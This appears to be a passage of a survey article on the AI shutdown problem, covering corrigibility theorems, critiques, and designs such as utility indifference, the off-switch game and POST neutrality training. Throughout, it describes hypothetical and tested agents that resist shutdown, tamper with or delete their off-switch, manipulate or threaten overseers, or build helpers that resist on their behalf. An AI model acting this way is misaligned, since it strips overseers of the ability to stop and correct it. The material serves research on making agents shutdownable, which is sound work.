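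A robot has to predict an interruption to prepare for it, but the method works by keeping interruptions out of the robot's predictions. A robot that knows when it will be switched off could put the boxes away first, or be out of reach at 2 a.m. The designer could turn a nightly stop into an ordinary deadline by making "be parked by two o'clock" part of the task, but this wouldn't help with a stop announced at short notice.

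Leike and colleagues also warn that their off-switch test can break if the agent knows beforehand whether someone will interrupt it. Later work has mostly dealt with other parts of the problem. Conrad and colleagues studied how drones behave when they regain control. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent language models a "scheduled shutdown" message, but it told them to stop immediately. None of these studies proves that an agent can use a warning to prepare for a stop without also learning to avoid it.

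## Why might an agent that plans ahead resist being stopped?

A robot that can predict its 2 a.m. shutdown can also try to prevent it, even if no one has ever switched it off before. The main criticism of safe interruptibility is that it doesn't address this problem. As Yudkowsky stressed, it covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions.

In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, an ordinary Sarsa agent learns to avoid state 2 only after being interrupted there many times. An agent with an accurate model of its own interruptions could predict them and avoid state 2 from the first step, so fixing the learning rule would not prevent the avoidance.

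Yudkowsky's other criticism is that a more advanced agent might know about the code that makes it plan as if no interruption were coming, and would have no reason to preserve that code. If the agent could edit its software or write a successor, it could leave it out. Orseau and Armstrong's proof doesn't cover this case, because their ideal agent never reasons about its own off-switch.

### Staying on as a means to an end

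An agent can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the owner, and its goal includes no penalty for murder.

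In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general version of this argument, known as instrumental convergence. He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as survival and resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent can have several goals at once. Thorstad, a philosopher, could use money for many goals but would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people and the rule of law matter too. The chess robot has no second goal to hold it back. The argument for existential risk also depends on a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue survival or power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent could want some power without going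 that far, just as most people want money but very few want to rule the world.

Even the first step is weaker than it seems if nobody knows what an agent wants. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires. Such an agent is only biased towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance or preserve its desires, and Gallow did not find a bias towards survival.

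*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defends the instrumental argument without relying on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent switched off before it finishes will achieve less of it, whatever the goal is. Clark concedes that this shows only that the agent has an incentive to stay on, not how strong that incentive is. Without knowing its strength, nobody can predict that an agent will act on it.

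### An agent with three choices

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, works out which agents would act on such an incentive. The agent faces a shutdown button that someone may press at the next step. If it leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h.

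Thornley's first theorem assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
- If it ranks two outcomes equally, it doesn't mind which of them gets more of the probability.
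- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

Under these conditions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will always try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which it prefers.

For example, suppose the agent's job is to discover facts, and it values each prospect by the expected number of facts. (The theorem doesn't require numerical values.) It expects to find 10 more facts if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. Let f be 0.1, g 0.5 and h 0.9. The last column shows a different agent, which expects to do more harm than good by continuing and assigns a value of −2 to running and 0 to shutting down.

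| Action | Chance of a press | Value if running is worth 10 | Value if running is worth −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | −1.8 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 5 | −1 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 1 | −0.2 |

If U is the value of running, P the value of shutting down and p the chance that the button is pressed, the value of each action is U − p(U − P). When U is larger than P, the agent wants p as small as possible, and when P is larger, it wants p as large as possible. It can't be relied on to leave the button alone in either case. Even a tiny difference between U and P gives it a reason to tamper, because tampering carries no penalty in this first version.

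The three probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which doesn't know it can be shut down and couldn't prevent a shutdown. Similarly, a safely interruptible agent eventually acts as if f, g and h were all zero, so it gains nothing by tampering. The theorem becomes relevant once an agent has realistic beliefs about its button.

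### Why usefulness makes it harder

Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to build an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one. Suppose the fact-finding agent could have a short or a long life and discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer whichever of two equally long lives yields more facts.

There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose the agent also has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or ranks them equal. A short life with three facts might then rank equal to a long life with three facts. But it couldn't also rank equal to a long life with four, because then the two long lives would rank equal to each other. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs. Each such preference can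 be a reason to tamper with the button, by the first theorem.

The third theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up to avoid shutdown. A useful agent has to be somewhat patient, so it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose someone will shut it down after the first step unless it spends that step preventing this. If it is indifferent to an extra idle step before shutdown, it will give up the 50 facts to stay on and find the 101. A more patient agent would give up even more. Developers could train an agent to care less about the future, but it would then be worse at any job that takes time.

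Limits on computing access could help even without changing what the agent wants. In the numerical example, switching from "leave" to "prevent" gains (g − f) × (U − P) = 0.4 × 10 = 4 facts, so the agent would sacrifice up to four facts to do it. If isolation let the agent lower the chance of a press only from 0.5 to 0.49, the gain would be 0.1 facts, and a small sacrifice would outweigh it. But an agent that can talk to the person at the button may still strongly influence whether they press it.

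Thornley doubts that people could get any real assurance from the obvious remedy, which is to drop the third assumption and train the agent to dislike tampering. First, the aversion might be too narrow. An agent punished for blocking a button in training might learn only not to block buttons. It could still hide behaviour people would object to, mislead them, make threats, set up a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Second, the aversion might be too weak. It could hold throughout training but give way when the agent finds an exceptionally good opportunity to achieve its goal. Nobody yet understands these systems well enough to measure how general or strong such an aversion is.

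Thornley doesn't conclude that the problem is impossible to solve. Each condition is a place to look for a solution, because people can be sure that an agent won't tamper only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley's work has concentrated on completeness.

### Goals that fit the training equally well

Thornley starts with an agent that already has preferences, whereas Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what preferences training is likely to produce. They begin by noting that many goals can explain the same good behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted the training equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

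Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a completely new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume the agent has learned a goal picked at random from all the goals that fit its training. None of the states it can now reach appeared in training, so training puts no limit on how much value they have under that goal.

Suppose one such goal gives a one-time reward of 5 for shutting down and a reward of 0.2 for every step the agent spends in a certain room. With a discount γ of 0.9, staying in the room forever is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.2 and staying in the room forever is worth 5 × 10 = 50, so the agent stays on. Both goals fit the training equally well, because neither reward came up in training.

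If the agent could go to any of nine such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown would have nine counterparts that favour staying on. With n rooms, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour staying on. This requires the agent to care enough about the future that repeated visits to a room outweigh a single reward for shutting down. As the discount factor γ rises, more rooms meet this condition.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and would like later work to test them. One easily overlooked assumption is that rewards are never negative. This excludes any goal that penalizes the agent for damage it does, and such a penalty would give the agent a good reason to shut down.

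### Does training say nothing about new situations?

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that goals are chosen at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this to predicting what someone will do when they first come across an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave the albino snake alone too. Under random choice, though, every response that fits past experience would be equally likely, so the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each additional option, such as stealing the snake or using it to scare children.

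Thorstad argues that today's leading AI systems are more like this person than like the agent in the theorem. They learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. They may likewise have learned enough about shutdown requests to comply with one in new circumstances.

Thorstad's companion paper raises another problem with counting goals, in response to a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that for most ways of assigning rewards, the best choice tends to be one that keeps more options open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so it is usually not the best choice. Thorstad suggests replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same count, most agents would then choose Dreamland, and resistance to shutdown would be easy to solve. If an intelligent agent would instead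 see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states was never a good way to predict what it would choose. The objection seems to apply to Krakovna and Kramar's nine rooms as well.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act badly during a long task. Knowing that hacking is wrong also doesn't help much if an agent mistakes real systems for a simulation, as the Claude model did.

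Defenders of Krakovna and Kramar could drop the assumption of a random choice and claim only that training may include too few shutdown requests or catastrophic risks to teach an agent how to respond to them. Thorstad agrees that this concern is reasonable and that more such experience in training would improve safety. But the theorem doesn't establish how large this gap in training is.

### What changes when somebody asks

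Thorstad's main reply to Thornley is that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running in general and still prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

One reason an agent might agree to stop is that the request can be evidence of danger. Suppose the fact-finding agent values continuing at 10 if all goes well and at −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and values shutting down at 0. It initially thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, so continuing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9. Then its operators urgently tell it to stop. If it takes this as a sign that they have seen something it missed, it might raise the chance to 5%. Continuing is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent prefers to shut down, as it would for any chance above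 about 1%.

This is compatible with Thornley's theorem. The agent now prefers that its shutdown button be pressed and would press it itself. Thornley counts that as a failure, since a useful agent shouldn't try to cause or prevent the pressing of its button. Thorstad drops this requirement, because nobody would mind an agent encouraging its own shutdown when it was about to cause a catastrophe.

The other reason is that an agent may care about respecting people's requests. It would then distinguish between tampering with a button after someone has asked it to stop and tampering when nobody has, which contradicts Thornley's third assumption. Thornley's doubts about a trained aversion to tampering would seem to apply to trained respect for requests too, since it could also be too narrow or too weak. Thorstad answers that people would have to train the aversion to tampering by hand only if the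 agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore warnings about it. His dog doesn't always do what he wants, but "he will not eat me", and an agent that sometimes disobeys is likewise very different from one that would knowingly cause a catastrophe.

A defender could reply that both reasons apply only once a request has arrived, and that an agent with foresight can act earlier. An agent that regards requests as useful information should want to keep hearing them, but one that merely dislikes disobeying could make sure that nobody asks, like a teenager who turns off the phone before a parent can call them home. Thorstad's own definition of a well-behaved agent rules out trying to prevent requests, but respect for requests doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet this condition.

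Clark raises a related problem for agents that care about human welfare. Such an agent has a strong reason not to kill people, but it could find nonlethal ways to keep its overseers from using their power to stop it, such as influencing them or making itself indispensable. Suppose ten people can stop a system that serves a million. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare, harm that affects only those ten people counts for at most about 1/100,000 of the total, so a small improvement for everyone else could outweigh it.

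This reason to resist being stopped applies only to an agent that considers its goal settled and expects no benefit from correction. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer to people, and that researchers disagree about how common the first kind of agent is. So Clark and Thorstad partly agree. An agent that thinks people might know better has a reason to let them stop it, which it loses if it becomes sure they don't.

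### Resistance when little is at stake

Thorstad doesn't deny that some current models resist shutdown in some tests, or that future ones probably will, but questions whether this shows that a model would also resist when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. In the most comprehensive experiment Thorstad found, the models were solving maths problems and had no reason to think that continuing would hurt anyone. A model that ignored the shutdown may have just put its task first. Many goals that lead a model to finish its maths problems would also give it a reason not to destroy the world.

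The same reasoning limits any reassurance from models that do comply. If behaviour in harmless tasks is weak evidence of behaviour in a catastrophe, then a model that always abandons a maths problem when asked might not stop when the stakes are much higher. Experimenters can't create a real catastrophe, so they have to simulate one, and a model may notice the simulation.

### Likely to comply, or certain to?

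Thorstad disputes none of the proofs and chooses not to challenge five of Thornley's six assumptions. The disagreement is about what real agents will be like. On Krakovna and Kramar's result, Thorstad seems to have the better argument, because nothing known about large language models suggests that training sets their goals at random. Thornley's case is harder to dismiss because most of the six assumptions describe any competent planner. Whether it applies to a given agent therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agent learns from requests or cares about them.

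Thornley and Thorstad also set different standards. Thornley wants assurance that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button, and argues that no current training method provides it. Thorstad asks whether there is good reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe, and finds the existing arguments insufficient. Both could be right, because an agent might be very likely to stop when asked even if nobody could be confident enough of this to rely on it.

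The higher standard seems appropriate when the stop is a last line of defence, because people will mostly need it when something else has already gone wrong. If an agent with decent goals has misread its situation, a request gives it the information it lacks, and Thorstad's replies work well. But if training has given the agent bad goals, the same training may have failed to teach it to care about requests. Suppose the fact-finding agent gives a catastrophe a value of 0 instead of −1,000. An urgent request still raises its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%, but the value of continuing falls only from 9.99 to 9.5, so it continues.

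## Which designs would make an agent accept being stopped?

A designer could compensate an agent for what it loses by stopping, or keep it unsure about what people want. Other designs give the agent no preference about how long it runs, rank the stop command above every task, or make shutdown the agent's goal.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) looked for a way to make an AI indifferent to being destroyed, because standing ready to destroy it offers little protection. If a person held a detonator, ready to set off explosives at the first hint of betrayal, a very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

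Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains the method for a shutdown button. The agent has one utility function, U_X, for normal operation and another, U_Y, for shutting down safely. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_Y plus a compensation, θ:

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

Here max E means the expected utility of the best plan available to the agent.

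Suppose the fact-finding agent expects a utility of 10 from running and 0 from shutting down, so θ is 10. If it leaves the button alone and the chance of a press is 0.5, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10. If it lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, its expected utility is still 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 10) = 10. The agent gains nothing by tampering, so even a slight loss of utility from doing so would deter it.

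But the agent also has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose it could delete its shutdown program and use the freed memory to find another 0.1 facts. If someone then pressed the button, the agent would carry on, and U_Y might score that outcome at −50. The compensation would rise to 10.1 − (−50) = 60.1, bringing the agent's total to −50 + 60.1 = 10.1. The agent therefore expects 10.1 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it deletes the program to gain 0.1. Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with discovering this flaw.

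Fixing the compensation at 10 in advance would remove the flaw, but if the agent later expected to find 30 facts, it would lose 20 by shutting down and would again have a reason to protect itself.

Thornley (2025) adds in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an indifferent agent behaves as if it were certain nobody will ever shut it down. It may therefore start a long project just before a shutdown it expects, as a safely interruptible robot would.

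In another version, the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed, say at 25%, whatever it does. It then has no reason to try to change that chance, but it can exploit the fixed number. Arbital gives the example of an agent that buys a lottery ticket and commits itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins. Since the agent always gives the button staying unpressed a weight of 75%, it behaves as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

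In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) went beyond indifference by also requiring the agent to repair broken safety measures and pass on its shutdown behaviour to any systems it built. They analysed several utility functions, found that none met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

People could maintain the switch themselves, which works as long as the agent can't reach it. An indifferent agent doesn't object to the switch, but it would take it apart for a very small gain.

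### An agent that is unsure what people want

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the "off-switch game", in which an agent wants to do what a person would like but doesn't know exactly what that is. The agent is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is unknown. It can take the action, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or wait and let the person decide.

If the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least 0 and at least E[U], the value of acting at once.

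For example, suppose the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Unlike an indifferent agent, this one has a reason to keep the switch working, because the best it could expect without the person's decision is 0.

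The incentive to wait weakens as the agent becomes more confident or the person less reliable. If q is the agent's probability that the action is good and e is the chance that the person decides wrongly, waiting is worth 10q(1 − e) − 20(1 − q)e.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Value of waiting, if the person errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the agent stops waiting |
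| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 2% |

An agent that is 99% confident would therefore overrule a person who errs one time in twenty. An agent that is 60% confident and has a very unreliable overseer would switch itself off, which is usually harmless. An agent that is 99% confident when it should be 60% confident is dangerous, because it goes ahead with an action whose real expected value is −2. So Clark accepts the argument for deference only if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right and the person is sufficiently rational.

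Higher stakes can restore the incentive to defer. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −20, an agent that is 99% confident values acting at 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and values waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time at about 8.9. So even a confident agent will defer if it believes a mistake could be terrible, but this works only if the agent shares people's view of what is terrible.

Also in 2017, Tobias Wängberg and colleagues extended the game by treating the person as a rational player whose preferences the agent doesn't know. They could then calculate the agent's best choice for any beliefs it holds about the person, whereas the original analysis of human error relied on particular probability distributions.

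They also mentioned making an agent believe that shutdown is impossible. Thornley objects that the agent might discover the truth once it is in use. If it didn't, the false belief could distort its other beliefs, for instance by leading it to invent laws of physics that rule out shutdown.

In *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might still not defer. First, it might not value learning. The calculation above assumes an agent that maximises expected value, but agents that make decisions in some other ways can turn down free information. Second, even an agent that wants to learn may doubt that it will learn what people really prefer. For example, someone might press the button by accident or because an attacker has misled them.

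### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley's own proposal is meant to work even if training gives the agent bad goals. Thornley drops the assumption that the agent has complete preferences, which the theorem about short and long lives requires. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Under "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, the agent can prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same number of steps before shutdown.

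"Prefer" describes behaviour here. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference if it sometimes chooses each. A POST agent picks at random between a short life with three facts and a long life with three facts. It still picks at random if the long life offers four, whereas an agent that had valued the two lives equally would now always choose the long one.

Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will be shut down. Whether it resists or not, there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so it can compare the two actions separately for each length of time it might run.

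Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists being stopped, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to run for longer.

| Action | Chance of the shorter run | Paperclips in the shorter run | Paperclips in the longer run | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

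An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but an agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) allows it. Whether the POST agent runs for the shorter or the longer time, it gets more paperclips by allowing shutdown than by resisting, and it doesn't care which of the two times it gets.

This step also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Thornley compares the agent to a customer in an ice-cream shop whose free flavour is chosen by the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley calls the resulting property Neutrality. A neutral agent never resists shutdown if it could have used the same time and resources to get more of what it wants if shutdown came at one time, without getting less if it came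 at any other.

Often, though, neither option is at least as good at every length. For these cases Thornley derives a stronger rule. If u_l(X) is the expected utility of option X given a run of length l, an ordinary agent maximises

Σ P(l | X) × u_l(X),

whereas a POST agent that also meets some standard conditions of rational choice maximises

Σ u_l(X).

The probabilities don't affect the agent's choices, so it ignores its own influence on when it is shut down. A designer can still give some lengths more weight than others by rescaling the utilities, as long as the weights don't depend on what the agent does.

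A neutral agent can plan ahead. Suppose it can earn its user either $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 at the second step if it is still running. The agent adds what it would earn if shut down before the second step to what it would earn if it kept running. Earning the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their risk of dying at any moment. A neutral robot would still look out for cars, because being hit by one doesn't count as receiving a shutdown signal.

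### Where a neutral agent goes wrong

An agent that ignores how its actions affect when it is shut down can behave recklessly. Suppose it can either earn $1 today by honest work, with a 1% chance that people will shut it down tonight, or steal $2, with a 99% chance that they will. Either way, it earns another $100 if it is still running tomorrow. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft only $3, but this agent steals because theft earns more for each shutdown time: $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down tonight, and $102 rather than $101 if it is not.

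Thornley answers that the agent won't resist shutdown, so people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. Only the agent's neutrality has to be right the first time. This is a good reply if the agent steals $2, but shutdown and retraining don't help if its first reckless act does irreversible harm.

A neutral agent can also block its shutdown button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes installing several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

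A less obvious failure occurs if the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. If it resists and keeps running, it may conclude that it is powerful and will therefore make ten paperclips at the next step. Resisting would then look better in the case where it runs longer. But surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so Thornley expects any resistance of this kind to be weak and take little effort.

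The agent might also play a version of the lottery trick. In one of Thornley's examples, it is sure to earn $2. There is a 50% chance that it will then run to the last step and earn nothing more. Otherwise, people will probably shut it down early, but if they don't, it will earn another $3. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only in this second case. If the robot is free, the agent builds it, because its average earnings from a long run rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while a short run still brings $2. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, because it would lose $1 at either length and gain only 83 cents on average from a long run.

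People can therefore discourage resistance by attaching drawbacks to it. Even a weak and patchy trained aversion to tampering would help by adding one, because a neutral agent won't accept a drawback merely to run longer.

An agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley points out that exact copies would be neutral too. To make helpers that are just as capable but not neutral, the agent would probably have to train them, which people could notice more easily than copying.

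Neutrality seems to share one weakness with utility indifference. A neutral agent wouldn't use any resources to repair a broken shutdown button, because the repair would affect only when it shuts down, so people would still have to maintain the button.

### Training an agent to be neutral

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* introduced a way to train such agents, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent repeats a task many times under conditions that look the same to it each time. In round i, it receives the following reward for collecting a coin worth c:

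λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at the chosen length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. If it collects every available coin in the third round, it earns 0.8 for another long run or 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a short one. The reward therefore favours a balance between the lengths. Because every round looks the same to the agent, it can achieve this balance by choosing at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long run that offers more coins.

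Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this on small grids with coins and a button that delays shutdown. They trained agents for 100 million steps with PPO and A2C, then tested them on new grids. They measured neutrality as −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), which is 1 if the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

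| Agent | Neutrality on new grids | Usefulness on new grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A neutrality of 0.75 is fairly far from an even split, since an agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about the same. The researchers were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids but worse on new ones, perhaps because acting partly at random kept the DReST agents from memorising particular grids.

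In a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers trained two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on written choices between shorter and longer runs. They then tested whether the models would give something up to delay shutdown, a kind of choice the training hadn't covered.

In one test, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, which would leave a draft scoring 9. The model can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but this takes time and lowers both scores by one point. A model that maximised its expected score would do this, because the expected score rises from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral model would not, because its draft would be worse whether the shutdown came early or late.

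Training lowered the average probability of paying to delay shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, delaying was the more likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. After training, it was the more likely choice on fewer than 1% of prompts for Qwen and on none for Llama.

This is encouraging, but a fully neutral agent would never accept a worse result to delay shutdown, and these models still did so about a quarter of the time. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved the result however long it ran. It may have learned to leave shutdown alone in general. The models were also choosing between written options rather than facing shutdown during a real task.

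### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST agents give up too much. Suppose a short run offers 2 coins, and pressing the delay button gives access to 100. An ordinary agent presses it and collects 100, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 51. Both score 1 for usefulness, because each collects everything available at the length it chose. The loss has no upper limit, since the long run could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the usual meaning of usefulness.

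Thorstad compares the agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because you will wish you had kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley replies to this type of objection that the taxpayer prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This means the agent isn't irrational, but the user still loses 49 coins on average.

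A better reply is that an agent tosses a coin only when it can choose outright how long it runs, as in the grids. In real use, where every action leaves several lengths possible, a neutral agent should still invest and finish long projects. But it won't give up even a little to stay on. If its server lease were about to run out in the middle of a month's work, and this counted as shutdown, it wouldn't spend $1 of the project's money to renew the lease, so its user would have to renew it.

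This seems a modest drawback for most jobs, because the people who run an agent can decide how long it runs. It would be a bigger drawback for an agent that has to operate for months without supervision, though a reliable stop also matters most for such an agent. Thorstad's deeper objection is that nobody should accept this drawback until there is better evidence that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

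### Putting the stop command above everything else

In another design, the agent can have strong preferences about its work but ranks obedience higher. Suppose each option has two scores, c for obeying the current stop command and v for success at the task. The agent prefers the option with the higher c, and compares v only when the options have equal c.

An ordinary utility function such as 1,000c + v, where c measures obedience and v measures task value, doesn't give obedience absolute priority. If disobeying gained the agent 1,001 facts, each worth one unit of task value, it would disobey. Absolute priority requires a "non-Archimedean" utility function, in which no amount of task value is worth one unit of obedience.

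*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli et al., 2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an "assistance game", in which the agent tries to satisfy preferences that only a person knows. Each option pairs a shutdown instruction (1 for off, 0 for on) with an ordinary action. The person communicates both the current instruction and their preferences between actions. The model assumes that preferences about the task don't depend on the instruction, or vice versa. The agent can therefore remain uncertain about its task, as in the off-switch game, without the task's value becoming a reason to ignore the instruction.

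Giving obedience to shutdown absolute priority over the task causes a problem when the agent can't be certain it will obey. Suppose an agent is 99.99% sure that its shutdown program works, and another day of checks would raise this to 99.991%. No amount of useful work can outweigh that increase, so the agent keeps checking and never starts its task.

The designer could tell the agent to ignore differences below 0.01 percentage points. But the agent could then accept a long series of changes, each too small to count, that together made it hard to stop. Alternatively, the priority could apply only once someone has given the command to stop. The agent would then get on with its work, but it might also make sure that no command reached it.

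### Making shutdown the goal

An agent whose main goal is to be switched off has no reason to resist. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an earlier design of this kind, by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, "suicidal", because the agent shuts down immediately if it can. Such an agent is not very useful. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose having the agent do useful work as a means to being switched off.

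For instance, a designer could give the agent a single reward of 1 when it shuts down, multiplied by γ for each step it waits, so that shutdown after T steps is worth γ^T. If γ = 0.99 and people promise to switch the agent off after a job that takes 100 steps, doing the job is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, compared with 1 for immediate shutdown. The agent will do the job if it has no quicker way to get shut down.

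Goldstein and Robinson see this as a tripwire. If the agent became able to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off instead of harming people. It would do this even if people had overlooked the increase in its abilities, whereas the other designs rely on their safeguards continuing to work as the agent becomes more capable.

Soares and colleagues raised the main objection, which is that the agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of making the operators switch it off after 20 steps, and otherwise they wait until the job is done. Making the threat is worth 0.5 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59 to the agent, compared with 0.37 for just doing the job.

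Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious, because the agent and its frightened operators would both want it switched off, and the operators could do that at once. But the agent might do real damage to convince them. To remove that incentive, the operators would have to refuse to switch off an agent that was behaving dangerously, which would defeat the purpose of having a switch.

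David Dalrymple's milder proposal gives the agent time-limited goals, so that it prefers to shut down after a certain period. This would prevent it from planning far beyond its deadline, but it might still resist being stopped earlier.

### What each design needs

Developers can't yet build most of these designs into a large AI system. Armstrong's method and absolute priority both specify what an agent should value, but a language model acquires its values through training, and nobody knows how to write a chosen utility function into it. POST's main practical advantage is that its developers have a training method and some results, though only from small models and simple tasks. Perez reviewed the field in October 2026 and found real progress on the problem of shutdown resistance but no robust solution.

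| Design | What it assumes about the agent | What it assumes about the human | What it assumes about the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | Designers can write its utility function, including the compensation | People maintain the switch themselves | The agent can't damage or dismantle it |
| Off-switch game | It wants to serve people, and is no surer of what they want than it should be | People rarely make the wrong decision | A press reflects what people really want |
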